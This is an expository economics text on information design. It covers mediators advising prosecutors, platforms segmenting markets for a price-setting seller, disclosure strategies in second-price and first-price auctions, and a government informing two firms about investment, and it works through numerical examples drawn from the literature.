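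Suppose two prosecutors both know the truth and want a conviction. The mediator recommends conviction if both report guilt, conviction with probability 3/7 if both report innocence, and acquittal if they disagree. When the defendant is innocent and one prosecutor says so, the other can only lose by claiming guilt, because disagreement would reduce the chance of conviction from 3/7 to zero. Both tell the truth, and the judge again convicts 60% of defendants, although neither prosecutor has committed to anything and the mediator has verified nothing. However, the scheme is fragile because the prosecutors could agree to report guilt every time. Neither would then gain by reporting innocence instead, and a judge who expected this would learn nothing and again acquit everyone.

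## A platform that tells a seller about its buyers

Online marketplaces often know more about shoppers than the merchants selling through them do, and what the marketplaces share affects the prices those merchants charge. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015) study this as an information design problem in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*. The designer is a platform that knows each buyer's value, the most that buyer would pay. The receiver is a monopolist that sets prices. Each buyer wants one unit, which costs nothing to produce, and buys if the price is no higher than their value.

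Like the judge, the seller is the only player with a difficult choice, but its choice affects buyers, whose payoffs also count toward total welfare. In this section, total welfare is the seller's profit plus consumer surplus, which is what the buyers' purchases are worth to them minus what they pay.

The platform informs the seller by dividing the market into segments. The seller learns which segment each buyer belongs to, knows the mix of values in each segment, and charges each segment the price that earns the most there. A segmentation is an information structure. The mix of values in a segment is the seller's posterior belief about any buyer from it, and the segments must add up to the whole market, just as the judge's beliefs had to average to her prior. Full disclosure gives each value its own segment, so the seller can charge every buyer exactly what the good is worth to them.

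### The surplus triangle

Let $u$ be consumer surplus, $\pi$ profit, $\pi^*$ the profit from the best single price for the whole market, and $w^*$ the total value of the good to all buyers. Every segmentation must satisfy

$$u\ge 0,\qquad \pi\ge\pi^*,\qquad u+\pi\le w^*.$$

Consumer surplus cannot be negative because buyers can refuse to buy. Profit cannot fall below $\pi^*$ because the seller can always ignore the segments and charge everyone the same price. Their sum cannot exceed $w^*$ because that is all the surplus available to share. On a graph of consumer surplus against profit, these three limits enclose a right-angled triangle. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris prove that for every point in the triangle, there is a segmentation that attains it.

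In an example from Bergemann and Morris, a third of buyers have value 1, a third value 2 and a third value 3. A single price of 1 earns the seller an average of 1 per buyer in the market, a price of 2 earns 4/3 and a price of 3 earns 1. The seller therefore charges 2. The value-3 buyers gain 1 each, the value-2 buyers gain nothing and the value-1 buyers don't buy. Average consumer surplus is 1/3, and total welfare is 5/3 out of a possible 2. The corners of the triangle, written as (consumer surplus, profit), are (0, 4/3), (0, 2) and (2/3, 4/3). The single-price outcome is halfway along the bottom side.

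Earlier research mostly studied particular divisions of the market. The economist A. C. Pigou showed in 1920 that if a seller serves two segments with linear demand at a single price, and then starts charging them different prices, output stays the same and total welfare falls. The triangle shows that the effects can vary widely depending on the division. In the example, giving the seller data about its buyers could double consumer surplus or reduce it to zero.

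### One segmentation, two opposite outcomes

The following segmentation can achieve the corner that is best for buyers, (2/3, 4/3). The last three columns give the seller's profit per buyer in the segment at each price.

| Segment | Share of market | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Price 1 | Price 2 | Price 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2-3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
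| 2 only | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In each segment, the seller is indifferent between charging any of the values that the segment's buyers hold. A price of 2 is optimal in every segment, so the seller earns the same with segmentation as by charging everyone 2, which is $\tfrac23\times1+\tfrac16\times2+\tfrac16\times2=\tfrac43$.

If the seller settles ties by choosing the lowest price, it charges 1 in the 1-2-3 segment and 2 in the others. Everyone buys, and total welfare is 2, of which the seller gets 4/3 and the buyers get 2/3. If it settles ties by choosing the highest price, it charges 3, 3 and 2 in the three segments. Only half the buyers buy, and they pay their full value. Profit is still 4/3, but consumer surplus is zero, so total welfare falls to 4/3. Both choices maximise the seller's profit, so the same information can lead to either the highest possible consumer surplus or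 the lowest possible total welfare.

A platform can steer the seller's choice of price by changing the segments slightly, with almost no loss to its own objective. *The Limits of Price Discrimination with a Bayesian Seller* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which 49% of buyers have value 1 and 51% have value 2. With a single price, the seller charges 2 and earns an average of 1.02 per buyer, and buyers gain nothing. The platform can instead put all the value-1 buyers in a segment with most of the value-2 buyers, and leave out value-2 buyers who make up 3% of the market. The large segment contributes 0.97 to the seller's average profit across the whole market at a price of 1 and 0.96 at a price of 2, so the seller strictly prefers the lower price. Buyers gain 0.48, compared with 0.49 at the corner of the triangle, and total profit rises to 1.03 per buyer. A malicious platform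 can adjust its segments in the other direction, so that the seller strictly prefers high prices.

In the earlier working paper of the same title, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013) show why every market allows such a segmentation. If 2 is a best price for two mixes of the values 1, 2 and 3, it is also a best price for any blend of them. Every mix for which 2 is a best price is a blend of a few extreme ones, which they call extremal markets. In an extremal market, the seller earns the same profit by charging any of the values present, and 2 is one of them. This requires the share of buyers with value at least $v$ to equal the lowest value present divided by $v$, for each value $v$ present. Dividing the whole market into extremal markets therefore keeps profit at $\pi^*$, while the seller's choice among equally good prices moves consumer surplus between zero and its maximum. Full disclosure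 gives the remaining corner, and the platform can reach everything in between by randomising.

They also give a recipe for finding the segments. The first step puts as many buyers as possible into the 1-2-3 mix, which holds two thirds of the market when the value-1 buyers run out. The second step puts as many of the remaining buyers as possible into the 2-3 mix, until the value-3 buyers run out. The value-2 buyers who are left form the last segment.

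Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, corrects the 2015 article's side claim that one can always rearrange a segmentation so that each price applies in only one segment. If half the buyers have value 1 and half have value 2, a seller is indifferent between charging 1 and charging 2, and might charge each half the time. The rearranged version would need two segments with the same mix of values but different prices, and the article defines a segment by its mix alone. The claim holds if each segment also includes a recommended price. The correction does not affect the triangle theorem.

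### Rival aims that agree on efficiency

The table shows what each designer would bring about in the market with three equally common values.

| Designer's aim | Consumer surplus | Profit | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Highest consumer surplus | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 |
| Highest total welfare | 0 to 2/3 | 2 to 4/3 | 2 |
| Lowest total welfare | 0 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| No designer | 1/3 | 4/3 | 5/3 |

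A platform working for the seller and one working for the buyers both make sure that everyone buys. If some buyers were priced out, either platform could move them to a segment of their own, where the seller would charge them exactly their value. Profit would rise and no buyer would lose. The buyers' platform could then redesign the segments to give buyers the extra surplus.

A mediator that maximises total welfare is indifferent between the two outcomes and everything on the side of the triangle between them, because the price only moves money from buyer to seller and cancels out of the sum. As in the courtroom, the slightest extra weight on one party breaks the tie. Extra weight on the seller leads to full disclosure, and extra weight on the buyers leads to the corner that is best for them.

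Bergemann and colleagues suggest how each aim might arise in practice. An internet company that sells its data to merchants wants to sell as much information as possible, because merchants will pay for data that raises their profit. A company that gives its data away to benefit consumers, perhaps under pressure from regulators, would release only part of it. A platform that only wants buyers to do badly could choose any outcome on the left side of the triangle, where consumer surplus is zero and outcomes range from the most wasteful to an efficient one.

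### Which buyers gain

A planner maximising consumer surplus still has to choose among segmentations, because several achieve the maximum but divide it differently among buyers. The next table shows the average gain of buyers with each value, again for the market with three equally common values.

| Segmentation | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Consumer surplus | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
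| None, one price of 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| The three segments above, lowest prices | 0 | 1/3 | 5/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Cheap segment with more value-2 buyers | 0 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Values 1 and 2 together, value 3 apart | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/3 |

The calculations follow the method of Augias, Ghersengorin and Barreto (2024) in *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation*. They study a planner that puts more weight on buyers with low values, and argue that this makes sense when people differ in what they will pay mainly because they differ in what they can afford. Maximising consumer surplus can then favour the rich. In the three-segment scheme, the seller charges 1 in one segment because it includes value-1 buyers, but most of the benefit goes to the value-3 buyers in that segment. Value-1 buyers gain nothing from any segmentation, because the seller never charges less than the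 lowest value.

To help value-2 buyers, the planner can move some of them into the segment where the price is 1 and move equal numbers of value-3 buyers from there to the segment where the price is 2. Each swap takes 1 from a value-3 buyer and gives 1 to a value-2 buyer, so total consumer surplus doesn't change. The swaps must stop when two thirds of the buyers in the price-2 segment have value 3, because above that share the seller would charge 3 there. The third row shows the outcome at this limit.

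To go further, the planner must send some value-3 buyers to a segment where they pay 3. For every 1 that the value-2 buyers gain, the value-3 buyers lose 4, and the difference goes to the seller. The planner should do this only if it values a gain to a value-2 buyer more than four times as much as an equal gain to a value-3 buyer. Augias and colleagues find the same threshold in an example with shares of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Above this threshold, the planner accepts lower consumer surplus and higher profit, even though it gives profit no weight. They prove that such a planner never needs to sacrifice efficiency.

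Others would call the last row of the table unfair, because buyers who value the good more end up with less. In *Fair Price Discrimination*, Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues (2023) consider it natural to require that a buyer with a higher value gain at least as much as one with a lower value. Instead of choosing weights, they consider every welfare measure that treats buyers symmetrically and favours balanced gains, from the plain sum to the gain of the worst-off buyer. They construct a single segmentation that meets their requirement, serves every buyer and achieves at least an eighth of the best possible score on all of these measures. No segmentation that maximises consumer surplus exactly can guarantee any such fixed fraction in every market. An eighth is a weak guarantee, but they also show that no scheme can always guarantee more than two thirds.

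Some field evidence suggests that the distribution of gains matters. Augias and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Dubé and Misra (2023), in which personalised pricing lowered total consumer surplus but could raise consumer welfare under measures that give extra weight to equality.

If the seller does the segmenting, a regulator may be able to enforce a redistributive scheme just by requiring that certain proportions of buyers face certain prices and monitoring those prices. When everyone buys, profit per buyer equals the average price, and no other segmentation with the same proportion of buyers at each price can earn more. The seller therefore gains nothing by secretly changing which buyers face which price.

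### When buyers can choose their segment

The analysis so far assumes that the platform knows every buyer's value. Bergemann and Morris point out that if the platform had to ask, buyers would claim low values, even though the scheme benefits them as a group. Buyers can also move between segments in other ways. The games store Steam charges different prices in different regions, and some customers use virtual private networks to appear to be in poorer countries.

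*Strategy-proof Market Segmentation against Price Discrimination* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets buyers pick their own segments before the seller sets prices. In the 1-2-3 segment above, the seller is exactly indifferent between the three prices. If one more value-3 buyer joins, a price of 3 becomes strictly best, so the newcomer gains nothing by moving. The seller's indifference, which made the outcome depend on how it settled ties, therefore also keeps buyers from crowding into the low-price segment.

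Kuang and colleagues prove that in every segmentation that survives such moves, profit equals $\pi^*$ and consumer surplus lies between its single-price level and its maximum. In the example, consumer surplus can be anything from 1/3 to 2/3. No buyer does worse than under a single price. Full disclosure does not survive, because a value-3 buyer could join the value-1 buyers and pay 1. The result assumes that switching is free and that a single buyer's arrival can change a segment's price. If the seller ignored individual arrivals, only the single-price outcome would survive.

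### A platform with few signals

Full disclosure needs one signal for each possible buyer value, but a real platform may have only a few labels for its buyers. *Persuasion with Limited Communication* (Dughmi, Kempe and Qiang, 2018) shows that this limit affects the two aims very differently.

In one of their examples, out of every twelve buyers, two value the product at 1, one at 2, two at 3 and seven at 4. With a single price, the seller charges 4 and earns 28, out of a possible total surplus of 38. A platform can achieve the full 38 with two signals. It groups the two value-1 buyers with the value-2 buyer and one value-4 buyer, and in this group a price of 1 earns the seller as much as any other price. It puts everyone else in a second group, where prices of 3 and 4 both earn 24. If the seller charges the lower price in each group, all twelve buy. Profit stays at 28 and buyers gain 10,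 the most they could get with any number of signals.

A platform with two signals that works for the seller does best by singling out the seven value-4 buyers, who pay 4 each. The other five bring in 6 in total at a price of either 2 or 3. Profit rises to 34, but with so few signals the value-1 buyers are no longer served, and total welfare is at most 36. Dughmi and colleagues prove that signals chosen to maximise profit always group neighbouring values, as school grades group neighbouring marks, while signals that maximise total welfare may mix high and low values.

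The gap grows with the number of possible values, $n$. A platform needs at most on the order of $\log n\cdot\log(1/\varepsilon)$ signals to secure a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the maximum total welfare. This is because it can separate from any market a single segment that captures a share of order $1/\log n$ of the welfare, then repeat the step on what remains.

A seller's profit, by contrast, can fall far short of its maximum when there are only a few signals. Suppose there are $n$ possible values, $1, 2, 4, \dots, 2^{n-1}$, and the share of buyers with value at least $v$ is $1/v$ for each possible value $v$. Each of these prices then earns 1 in the whole market, so no segment can contribute more than 1, and a seller with $M$ signals earns at most $M$. A fully informed seller earns $(n+1)/2$. With 20 possible values, a seller with two signals earns at most 2 out of a possible 10.5.

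### A platform that knows less

Missing information can hurt a platform working for the buyers more than one working for the seller. Suppose, unlike in the original model, that each unit costs the seller 0.5 and the platform doesn't know it. In the 1-2-3 segment, prices of 1, 2 and 3 now earn the seller 0.5, 0.75 and about 0.83 per buyer, so the seller charges 3, even though the platform designed the segment for a price of 1. A platform working for the seller would avoid this problem because full disclosure is best for the seller whatever its costs.

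Deng and colleagues analyse a platform that knows only how likely each possible seller cost is. No single mix of buyers' values can make the seller indifferent at every possible cost, so both the buyers' best corner and the corner with the lowest total welfare may be unattainable. The attainable region can have a complicated shape, but Deng and colleagues give a fast algorithm for finding the best segmentation for any weights on profit and consumer surplus. *Algorithmic Price Discrimination* (2019) similarly finds that a platform with only noisy information about buyers' values may be unable to deliver the full consumer surplus.

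Privacy rules can deliberately add noise to the platform's information. *The Limits of Price Discrimination Under Privacy Constraints* (Fallah, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) models a rule under which the seller sometimes sees a randomly generated mix of buyers' values instead of a segment's true mix, and assumes that the seller does not know the make-up of the whole market. Under these assumptions, both the highest and the lowest profit that segmentation can produce fall. The lowest possible consumer surplus rises above zero, because a misinformed seller sometimes charges less than it could.

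A privacy rule protects buyers against the worst a platform could do, but it may also lower the highest consumer surplus that a well-meaning platform could give them. When high and low values are far apart, a seller that doesn't trust the information it gets may risk a high price, even in a segment full of low-value buyers. A stricter rule does not always strengthen these effects.

Limits on prices change the result less. *The Limits of Interval-Regulated Price Discrimination* (2024) finds that when a regulator restricts the prices a seller may charge, the attainable pairs still form a triangle, but the highest total welfare the restriction allows replaces $w^*$.

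Tekdir (2026), in *The Welfare Limits of Market Segmentation with Captive Consumers*, studies two firms that each have some captive customers and compete for the rest. Tekdir finds that, among all possible markets with a given level of industry profit, consumers do worst when the firms can tell captive customers from contested ones. They do best in an unsegmented market where the two firms have equally many captives. If the firms have unequal numbers of captives and some customers are contested, no segmentation can make consumers as well off as in that best case.

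## How much an auctioneer tells the bidders

A seller sometimes knows more than the buyers about what they are bidding for. A web publisher, for example, may know a visitor's age, location and browsing history when it auctions the chance to show that visitor an advertisement. The value of this chance to an advertiser depends on the visitor, so the publisher decides how well the bidders know their own values by choosing what to tell them. Bergemann, Heumann and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions*, study this choice in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

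In such an auction, a bidder can do no better than bid what the object is worth to them, or its expected value if they are unsure. Bidding more would change the result only by making them win at a price above that value, and bidding less only by making them lose when the price was below it. A designer that controls what bidders believe about their values therefore controls their bids. In this section, total welfare is the seller's revenue plus the bidders' surplus, which is the winner's value minus the price. The price cancels out, so total welfare equals the winner's value.

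### Two bidders

Suppose two bidders each have a value of 0 or 1, independently and with equal chance, and neither knows their own value. Under full disclosure, both bid their values. The price is 1 only if both values are 1, so revenue averages 1/4. The winner has a value of 1 unless both values are 0, so total welfare averages 3/4. Under no disclosure, both bid 1/2 and a coin toss picks the winner, so revenue and total welfare both average 1/2.

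No information structure about the bidders' own values can give the seller more than this, or leave total welfare lower. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the bidders' expected values after they hear from the seller. Revenue is the smaller of the two, and the winner is the bidder with the larger. Each bidder's expected value must average to the prior mean of 1/2, so

$$\mathrm{E}[\min(w_1,w_2)]\;\le\;\mathrm{E}[w_1]=\tfrac12\;\le\;\mathrm{E}[\max(w_1,w_2)].$$

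The left side is revenue and the right side is total welfare. Telling the bidders nothing makes all three terms equal, so it is best for the seller and worst for total welfare.

The smaller and the larger of two numbers add up to their sum, so revenue and total welfare here always add up to 1. Any revenue the seller gains by hiding information lowers total welfare by the same amount, and the bidders lose twice that amount. A seller that wants revenue therefore makes the same choice as a malicious mediator, and a designer working for the bidders makes the same choice as a benevolent one. The argument works for any two bidders whose values have the same average, not only when the values are 0 or 1.

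### More competition

With more than two bidders, the seller's interests are no longer directly opposed to total welfare, because there are bids besides the top two. In the next table, each bidder's value is still 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Bidders | Disclosure | Revenue | Bidders' surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | Full | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | None | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
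| 3 | Full | 1/2 | 3/8 | 7/8 |
| 5 | None | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 5 | Full | 13/16 | 5/32 | 31/32 |

Under full disclosure, the price is 1 whenever at least two bidders have a value of 1, which happens with probability 1/2 with three bidders and 13/16 with five. Uninformed bidders bid 1/2, however many there are. So the seller prefers to disclose nothing with two bidders, is indifferent between full disclosure and none with three, and prefers full disclosure with five.

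With three bidders, the seller can earn more by disclosing some information than by disclosing everything or nothing. Suppose it tells each value-0 bidder the truth with probability 1/2 and sends everyone else the same encouraging message. Each bidder then receives the message with probability 3/4. A bidder who receives it has a value of 1 with probability 2/3, and so bids 2/3. At least two of the three bidders receive it with probability 27/32, so expected revenue is $\tfrac23\times\tfrac{27}{32}=\tfrac9{16}$. Expected total welfare is 21/32, well below the 7/8 under full disclosure.

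### Which values to hide

This scheme is an example of upper censorship, in which a bidder learns their value exactly if it is below a cutoff, and otherwise learns only that it is above the cutoff. Under lower censorship, a bidder learns their value exactly if it is above the cutoff, and otherwise learns only that it is below. Full disclosure and no disclosure are extreme cases of both.

Bergemann, Heumann and colleagues prove that upper censorship maximises revenue for any number of bidders. To see why, rank bidders by their percentile $t$ in the distribution of values, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Let $W(t)$ be the expected value that a bidder at percentile $t$ holds after disclosure. If there are $N$ bidders, the second-highest of them is at percentile $t$ with density $s_N(t)=N(N-1)t^{N-2}(1-t)$, and revenue is

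$$R=\int_0^1 W(t)\,s_N(t)\,dt.$$

The density $s_N(t)$ measures how often a bidder at percentile $t$ sets the price. With three or more bidders, it rises until $t=(N-2)/(N-1)$ and then falls to zero, because bidders near the very top usually win and so seldom set the price. When the seller pools a range of percentiles, everyone in the range bids the average value for that range, so lower-ranked bidders bid more and higher-ranked ones bid less. This raises revenue if the lower-ranked bidders set the price more often. The seller should therefore pool at the top, and extend the pool down to the percentile $q$ where the density equals its average over the pool:

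$$s_N(q)=\frac{1}{1-q}\int_q^1 s_N(t)\,dt.$$

With two bidders, the density falls throughout the interval from 0 to 1, so the seller pools everyone. With three bidders, the equation reduces to $6q=1+2q$, so $q=1/4$, as in the scheme above. With five, $q$ is about 0.58. In the example with values of 0 and 1, the top 42% of bidders all have a value of 1, so pooling them withholds no information, and full disclosure is already optimal for the seller.

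The distribution of values doesn't appear in the equation. If the seller extends the pool slightly, the added bidders raise their bids from their own value $v$ to the pool's average $M$, but the average itself falls. The gain from the higher bids and the loss from the lower average are both proportional to $M-v$, so that factor cancels. The seller therefore needs to know only the number of bidders to choose the right percentile. In contrast, the best reserve price, the minimum price a seller will accept, depends on the distribution of values but not on the number of bidders.

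The expected number of bidders in the pool is $N(1-q)$. It is 2 with two bidders, 2.25 with three and about 2.08 with five, and it falls towards 1.79 as the number of bidders grows. If the pool is too small, it will often contain only one bidder, who then pays no more than the best bid from outside it, but if it is too large, its average value will be low and its members will bid less. Because the actual number in the pool varies, a very large auction still has about a 46% chance of having fewer than two bidders in it.

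### Other aims

*Information Design and Mechanism Design* extends the result to designers with other aims. Let $R$ be revenue and $U$ the bidders' surplus. The designer maximises

$$m\big[(1-|\lambda|)\,R+\lambda\,U\big],$$

where $\lambda$ lies between $-1$ and 1, and $m$ is 1 or $-1$. A negative $\lambda$ pits revenue against bidders' surplus, and setting $m=-1$ turns the problem into a minimisation. Upper censorship is optimal if $m=1$ and $\lambda\le\tfrac12$, and lower censorship is optimal in all other cases.

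When $\lambda=\tfrac12$, revenue and bidders' surplus count equally. A benevolent mediator ($m=1$) then discloses everything, because better-informed bidding makes the object more likely to go to the bidder who values it most. A malicious mediator ($m=-1$) discloses nothing, so that the winner is random. The next table compares four aims for five bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

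| Designer's aim | Who learns their exact value | Revenue | Bidders' surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest revenue | Bottom 58% | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| Highest bidders' surplus | Top 25% | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Highest total welfare | Everyone | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Lowest total welfare | No one | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

A designer working for the bidders pools the bottom $(N-2)/(N-1)$ of them by value. Many bidders in the pool have fairly high values and would drive up the price if they knew it. Because they don't, they bid only the pool's low average, and bidders as a group gain. A designer working for the seller raises revenue by only about 3% over full disclosure and cuts the bidders' surplus by about half.

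Both of these designers waste about 7% of the attainable total welfare. By contrast, a platform that told a seller about its buyers made sure every buyer was served, whether it worked for the seller or the buyers. An auction designer who controls only information must make bidders less sure of their values to change the price, which also makes it less clear who should win.

The optimal structure changes as the bidders' surplus gains weight relative to revenue. The 2022 paper's results imply that the pool at the top disappears once bidders' surplus counts half as much as revenue, and that full disclosure stays optimal until the two count equally. When surplus counts for more than revenue and there are three or more bidders, a pool opens at the bottom. *Information Design and Mechanism Design* describes the switch between the two kinds of censorship as discontinuous. The pool's location does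 change abruptly, from the top of the distribution to the bottom, but its size shrinks to zero before the change.

### What the censorship result assumes

The result assumes that bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution and initially know nothing about their own values. The designer must treat all bidders alike and tell each one only about their own value, through signals that are independent across bidders. For two or three bidders, treating them alike is best for the seller, but Bergemann, Heumann and colleagues have no general proof for more than three.

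The allocation rule is also fixed to give the object to the bidder with the highest expected value. With a reserve price, the seller may not sell, and has a reason to create a second pool. It can group bidders whose values are just below the reserve price with others just above it, so that the average matches the reserve price and all of them bid. If the seller can choose the whole auction as well as the information, some pooling becomes optimal everywhere in the distribution. In an example with five bidders, the seller sorts them into just two categories.

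Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2024), in *Bidder-Optimal Information Structures in Auctions*, find that when the seller can respond by changing the auction, a designer working for the bidders must balance efficiency against the risk that the seller excludes some bidders. The best information structure for the bidders fully discloses values at both ends of the distribution but not in the middle.

The result can still hold when bidders start with some information. Sorokin (2026), in *Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion*, considers bidders who already know which of several intervals contains their value. Within each interval, an optimal rule then reveals low values and pools high ones.

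The seller's problem is harder when bidders can find things out for themselves. An art buyer who hears only that a painting is probably worth a lot to them may pay for an appraisal. In *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions Revisited*, Tian (2026) lets each bidder choose, at a cost, how likely they are to discover their exact value after hearing from the seller. Bidders who already know their value have no reason to investigate, but those in the pool may. With three bidders, evenly spread values and costs that rise with the square of effort, Tian constructs a finer division of the pool that earns the seller more than any upper censorship. Upper censorship can also fail when there are only two possible values. A publisher whose advertisers buy their own data about visitors therefore can't rely on the simple percentile rule.

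### First-price auctions when the bidders' information is unknown

The censorship result carries over to first-price auctions, where the winner pays their own bid, because the usual auction formats earn the same revenue on average when signals are independent. However, bidders may also learn about one another's values, and an analyst may not know what they have learned. In *First-Price Auctions with General Information Structures*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2017) treat the designer as a metaphor, since no one actually chooses the bidders' information, and look for bounds that hold across all information structures and equilibria.

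In a short introduction to the paper, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris start with two bidders for whom the object has the same value $v$, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Total welfare is 1/2 whoever wins, so information affects only how the seller and the bidders divide it. If both bidders have the same information, their bids leave them no expected gain and revenue is 1/2. If one knows $v$ and the other knows nothing, the informed bidder bids $v/2$, and revenue is 1/3.

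Revenue is lowest, at 1/6, when each bidder gets an independent signal and the higher of the two signals equals $v$. Each bids a third of their signal, so the winning bid is $v/3$. To see what stops bids from going lower, suppose a bidder raises every bid below $w/3$ to $w/3$. They now win every time $v$ is below $w$, instead of half the time, but pay more. Their expected gains from these cases before and after the change are

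$$\frac12\int_0^w\Big(v-\frac v3\Big)dv=\frac{w^2}{6}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\int_0^w\Big(v-\frac w3\Big)dv=\frac{w^2}{6}.$$

The bidder is indifferent for every $w$. If the distribution of winning bids were any lower, some bidder would gain by bidding more. The 2017 paper extends this argument to find the lowest possible distribution of winning bids for any symmetric distribution of values.

If the bidders' values differ, information also affects who wins. With two bidders whose values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the higher value averages 2/3, which is the most total welfare can be. If each bidder knows only their own value, they bid half of it, and revenue is 1/3. Across all information structures, revenue can be as high as 2/3 or, by the paper's formula, as low as $5/3-\pi/2$, about 0.10. When revenue is highest, bidders have a good idea of the highest value but not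 of who holds it, so they bid aggressively and their surplus is zero. When revenue is lowest, their combined surplus is about 0.57. In both cases, the object goes to the bidder who values it most.

Total welfare is lowest when each bidder learns only the other's value and bids half of it. The bidder with the lower value then always wins, and total welfare is 1/3. Neither can gain by bidding differently: a bidder who bids $x/2$ wins whenever their own value is below $x$, when it averages $x/2$, so they expect to break even whatever they bid. (The short introduction has them bid the other's full value, but then every winner would pay more than the object was worth to them.)

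Sellers can use such bounds to choose between auction formats. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2018), in *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence*, rank formats by the lowest revenue they can produce for a given distribution of values. Across all equilibria, the first-price auction guarantees more revenue than the second-price auction or the English auction, in which the price rises until one bidder is left. Second-price auctions have some equilibria that are very bad for the seller, such as one in which a single bidder bids so high that the others bid zero and the winner pays nothing.

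### Bidders who know their own values

Information can do less damage to total welfare if bidders know their own values. Even without a mediator, though, a first-price auction can give the item to a bidder who values it less when bidders draw their values from different distributions. *First Price Auction is 1-1/e^2 Efficient* (Jin and Lu, 2022) gives an example in which Alice's value is always 1 and Bob's is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Alice bids below her value in the hope of paying less, randomising between 1/2 and 3/4. When Bob's value is 3/4, he bids 2/3 and beats her about 55% of the time.

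Jin and Lu prove that the price of anarchy for independent values is $1-1/e^2$, or about 0.865, so no equilibrium loses more than about 13.5% of the highest possible total welfare, whatever distributions the bidders' values come from. In *The Price of Stability for First Price Auction* (Jin and Lu, 2022), they ask how much better the best equilibrium must be, and what changes if a mediator who knows everyone's value can privately recommend bids. The table gives the share of the highest possible total welfare achieved in the worst case over all value distributions.

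| Setting | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| No mediator, independent values | 0.865 | 0.865 |
| No mediator, correlated values | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| Mediator, independent values | Between 0.632 and 0.865 | 1 |
| Mediator, correlated values | 0.632 | 1 |

Without a mediator, choosing the best equilibrium doesn't improve the guarantee, because some auctions have only one equilibrium and it comes arbitrarily close to the worst case. A benevolent mediator eliminates the loss. It tells the highest-value bidder to bid the second-highest value and everyone else to bid very slightly less than their own value. The highest-value bidder wins and could save only a tiny amount by bidding less, while the others could win only by paying at least what the object is worth to them.

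A malicious mediator can't push total welfare below $1-1/e$ (about 63%) of its maximum. Fujii proves similar bounds for games in which players share out sites or tasks. In the example where each bidder learned only the other's value, total welfare fell to half its maximum. Bidders who know their own values would refuse to make the bids that produced that outcome.

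## Two firms deciding whether to invest: receivers who affect each other

Bidders in an auction are rivals for a single object. In many other situations, one player's action can help or hurt the others and change what they want to do. Bergemann and Morris use a small game between two firms to study how this affects a designer of information.

Two firms each decide whether to invest. The state is good or bad with equal probability, and neither firm knows which. A firm that invests earns $x=0.55$ in the good state and loses 1 in the bad state, while a firm that doesn't invest earns nothing. Each firm also gets $\varepsilon$ if both invest, and $z$ if the other invests, whether or not it invests itself. Either number can be negative. A firm considers $\varepsilon$ when it decides, but ignores $z$ because it cannot influence what the other firm does.

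The designer is a government whose signals can depend on the state. In this section, total welfare is the sum of the two firms' payoffs.

### Two governments with different aims

Suppose first that $\varepsilon=0$. Let $p_G$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities that each firm invests in the good and the bad state. A firm that hears "invest" obeys if $p_B\le x\,p_G$, by the same calculation as for the depositor told to stay. As in the courtroom, the attainable pairs form a triangle. Its corners are no disclosure, full disclosure, and a policy that recommends investing always in the good state and with probability $x$ in the bad state. A government that wants investment for its own sake chooses this last policy, under which each firm invests 77.5% of the time.

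A benevolent government instead maximises total welfare, which is

$$W=(x+z)\,p_G+(z-1)\,p_B.$$

A firm that invests earns $x$ in the good state and loses 1 in the bad state. In either state, its investment gives the other firm $z$. The table shows total welfare at each corner for four values of $z$.

| Policy | $W$ | $z=-1$ | $z=-0.3$ | $z=0.5$ | $z=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
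| Full disclosure | $x+z$ | −0.45 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 2.55 |
| Most investment | $(1+x)z$ | −1.55 | −0.47 | 0.78 | 3.10 |

If $z$ is between $-0.55$ and 1, the benevolent government discloses everything. Firms then invest only in the good state, which maximises their combined payoff. If $z$ is above 1, perhaps because each firm trains workers whom the other can hire, an investment in the bad state costs the investing firm 1 but gives the other more than 1. The government then wants as much investment as possible, so it chooses the same policy as the government that cares only about investment. If $z$ is below $-0.55$, perhaps because each firm takes the other's customers, even an investment in the good state costs the other firm more than the investing firm gains. The government then discloses nothing, and neither firm invests, because investing without information loses 0.225 on average.

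The investment-seeking government chooses the same policy whatever $z$ is. That policy produces the lowest attainable total welfare when $z$ is negative, an intermediate level when $z$ is between 0 and 1, and the highest when $z$ is above 1. This is because the policy leaves a firm that hears "invest" indifferent, as the prosecutor left the judge, so on average the firms earn nothing from their own investments. Total welfare then consists entirely of the effects of their investments on each other. A malicious mediator would choose the same policy if $z$ were negative and disclose nothing if $z$ were positive.

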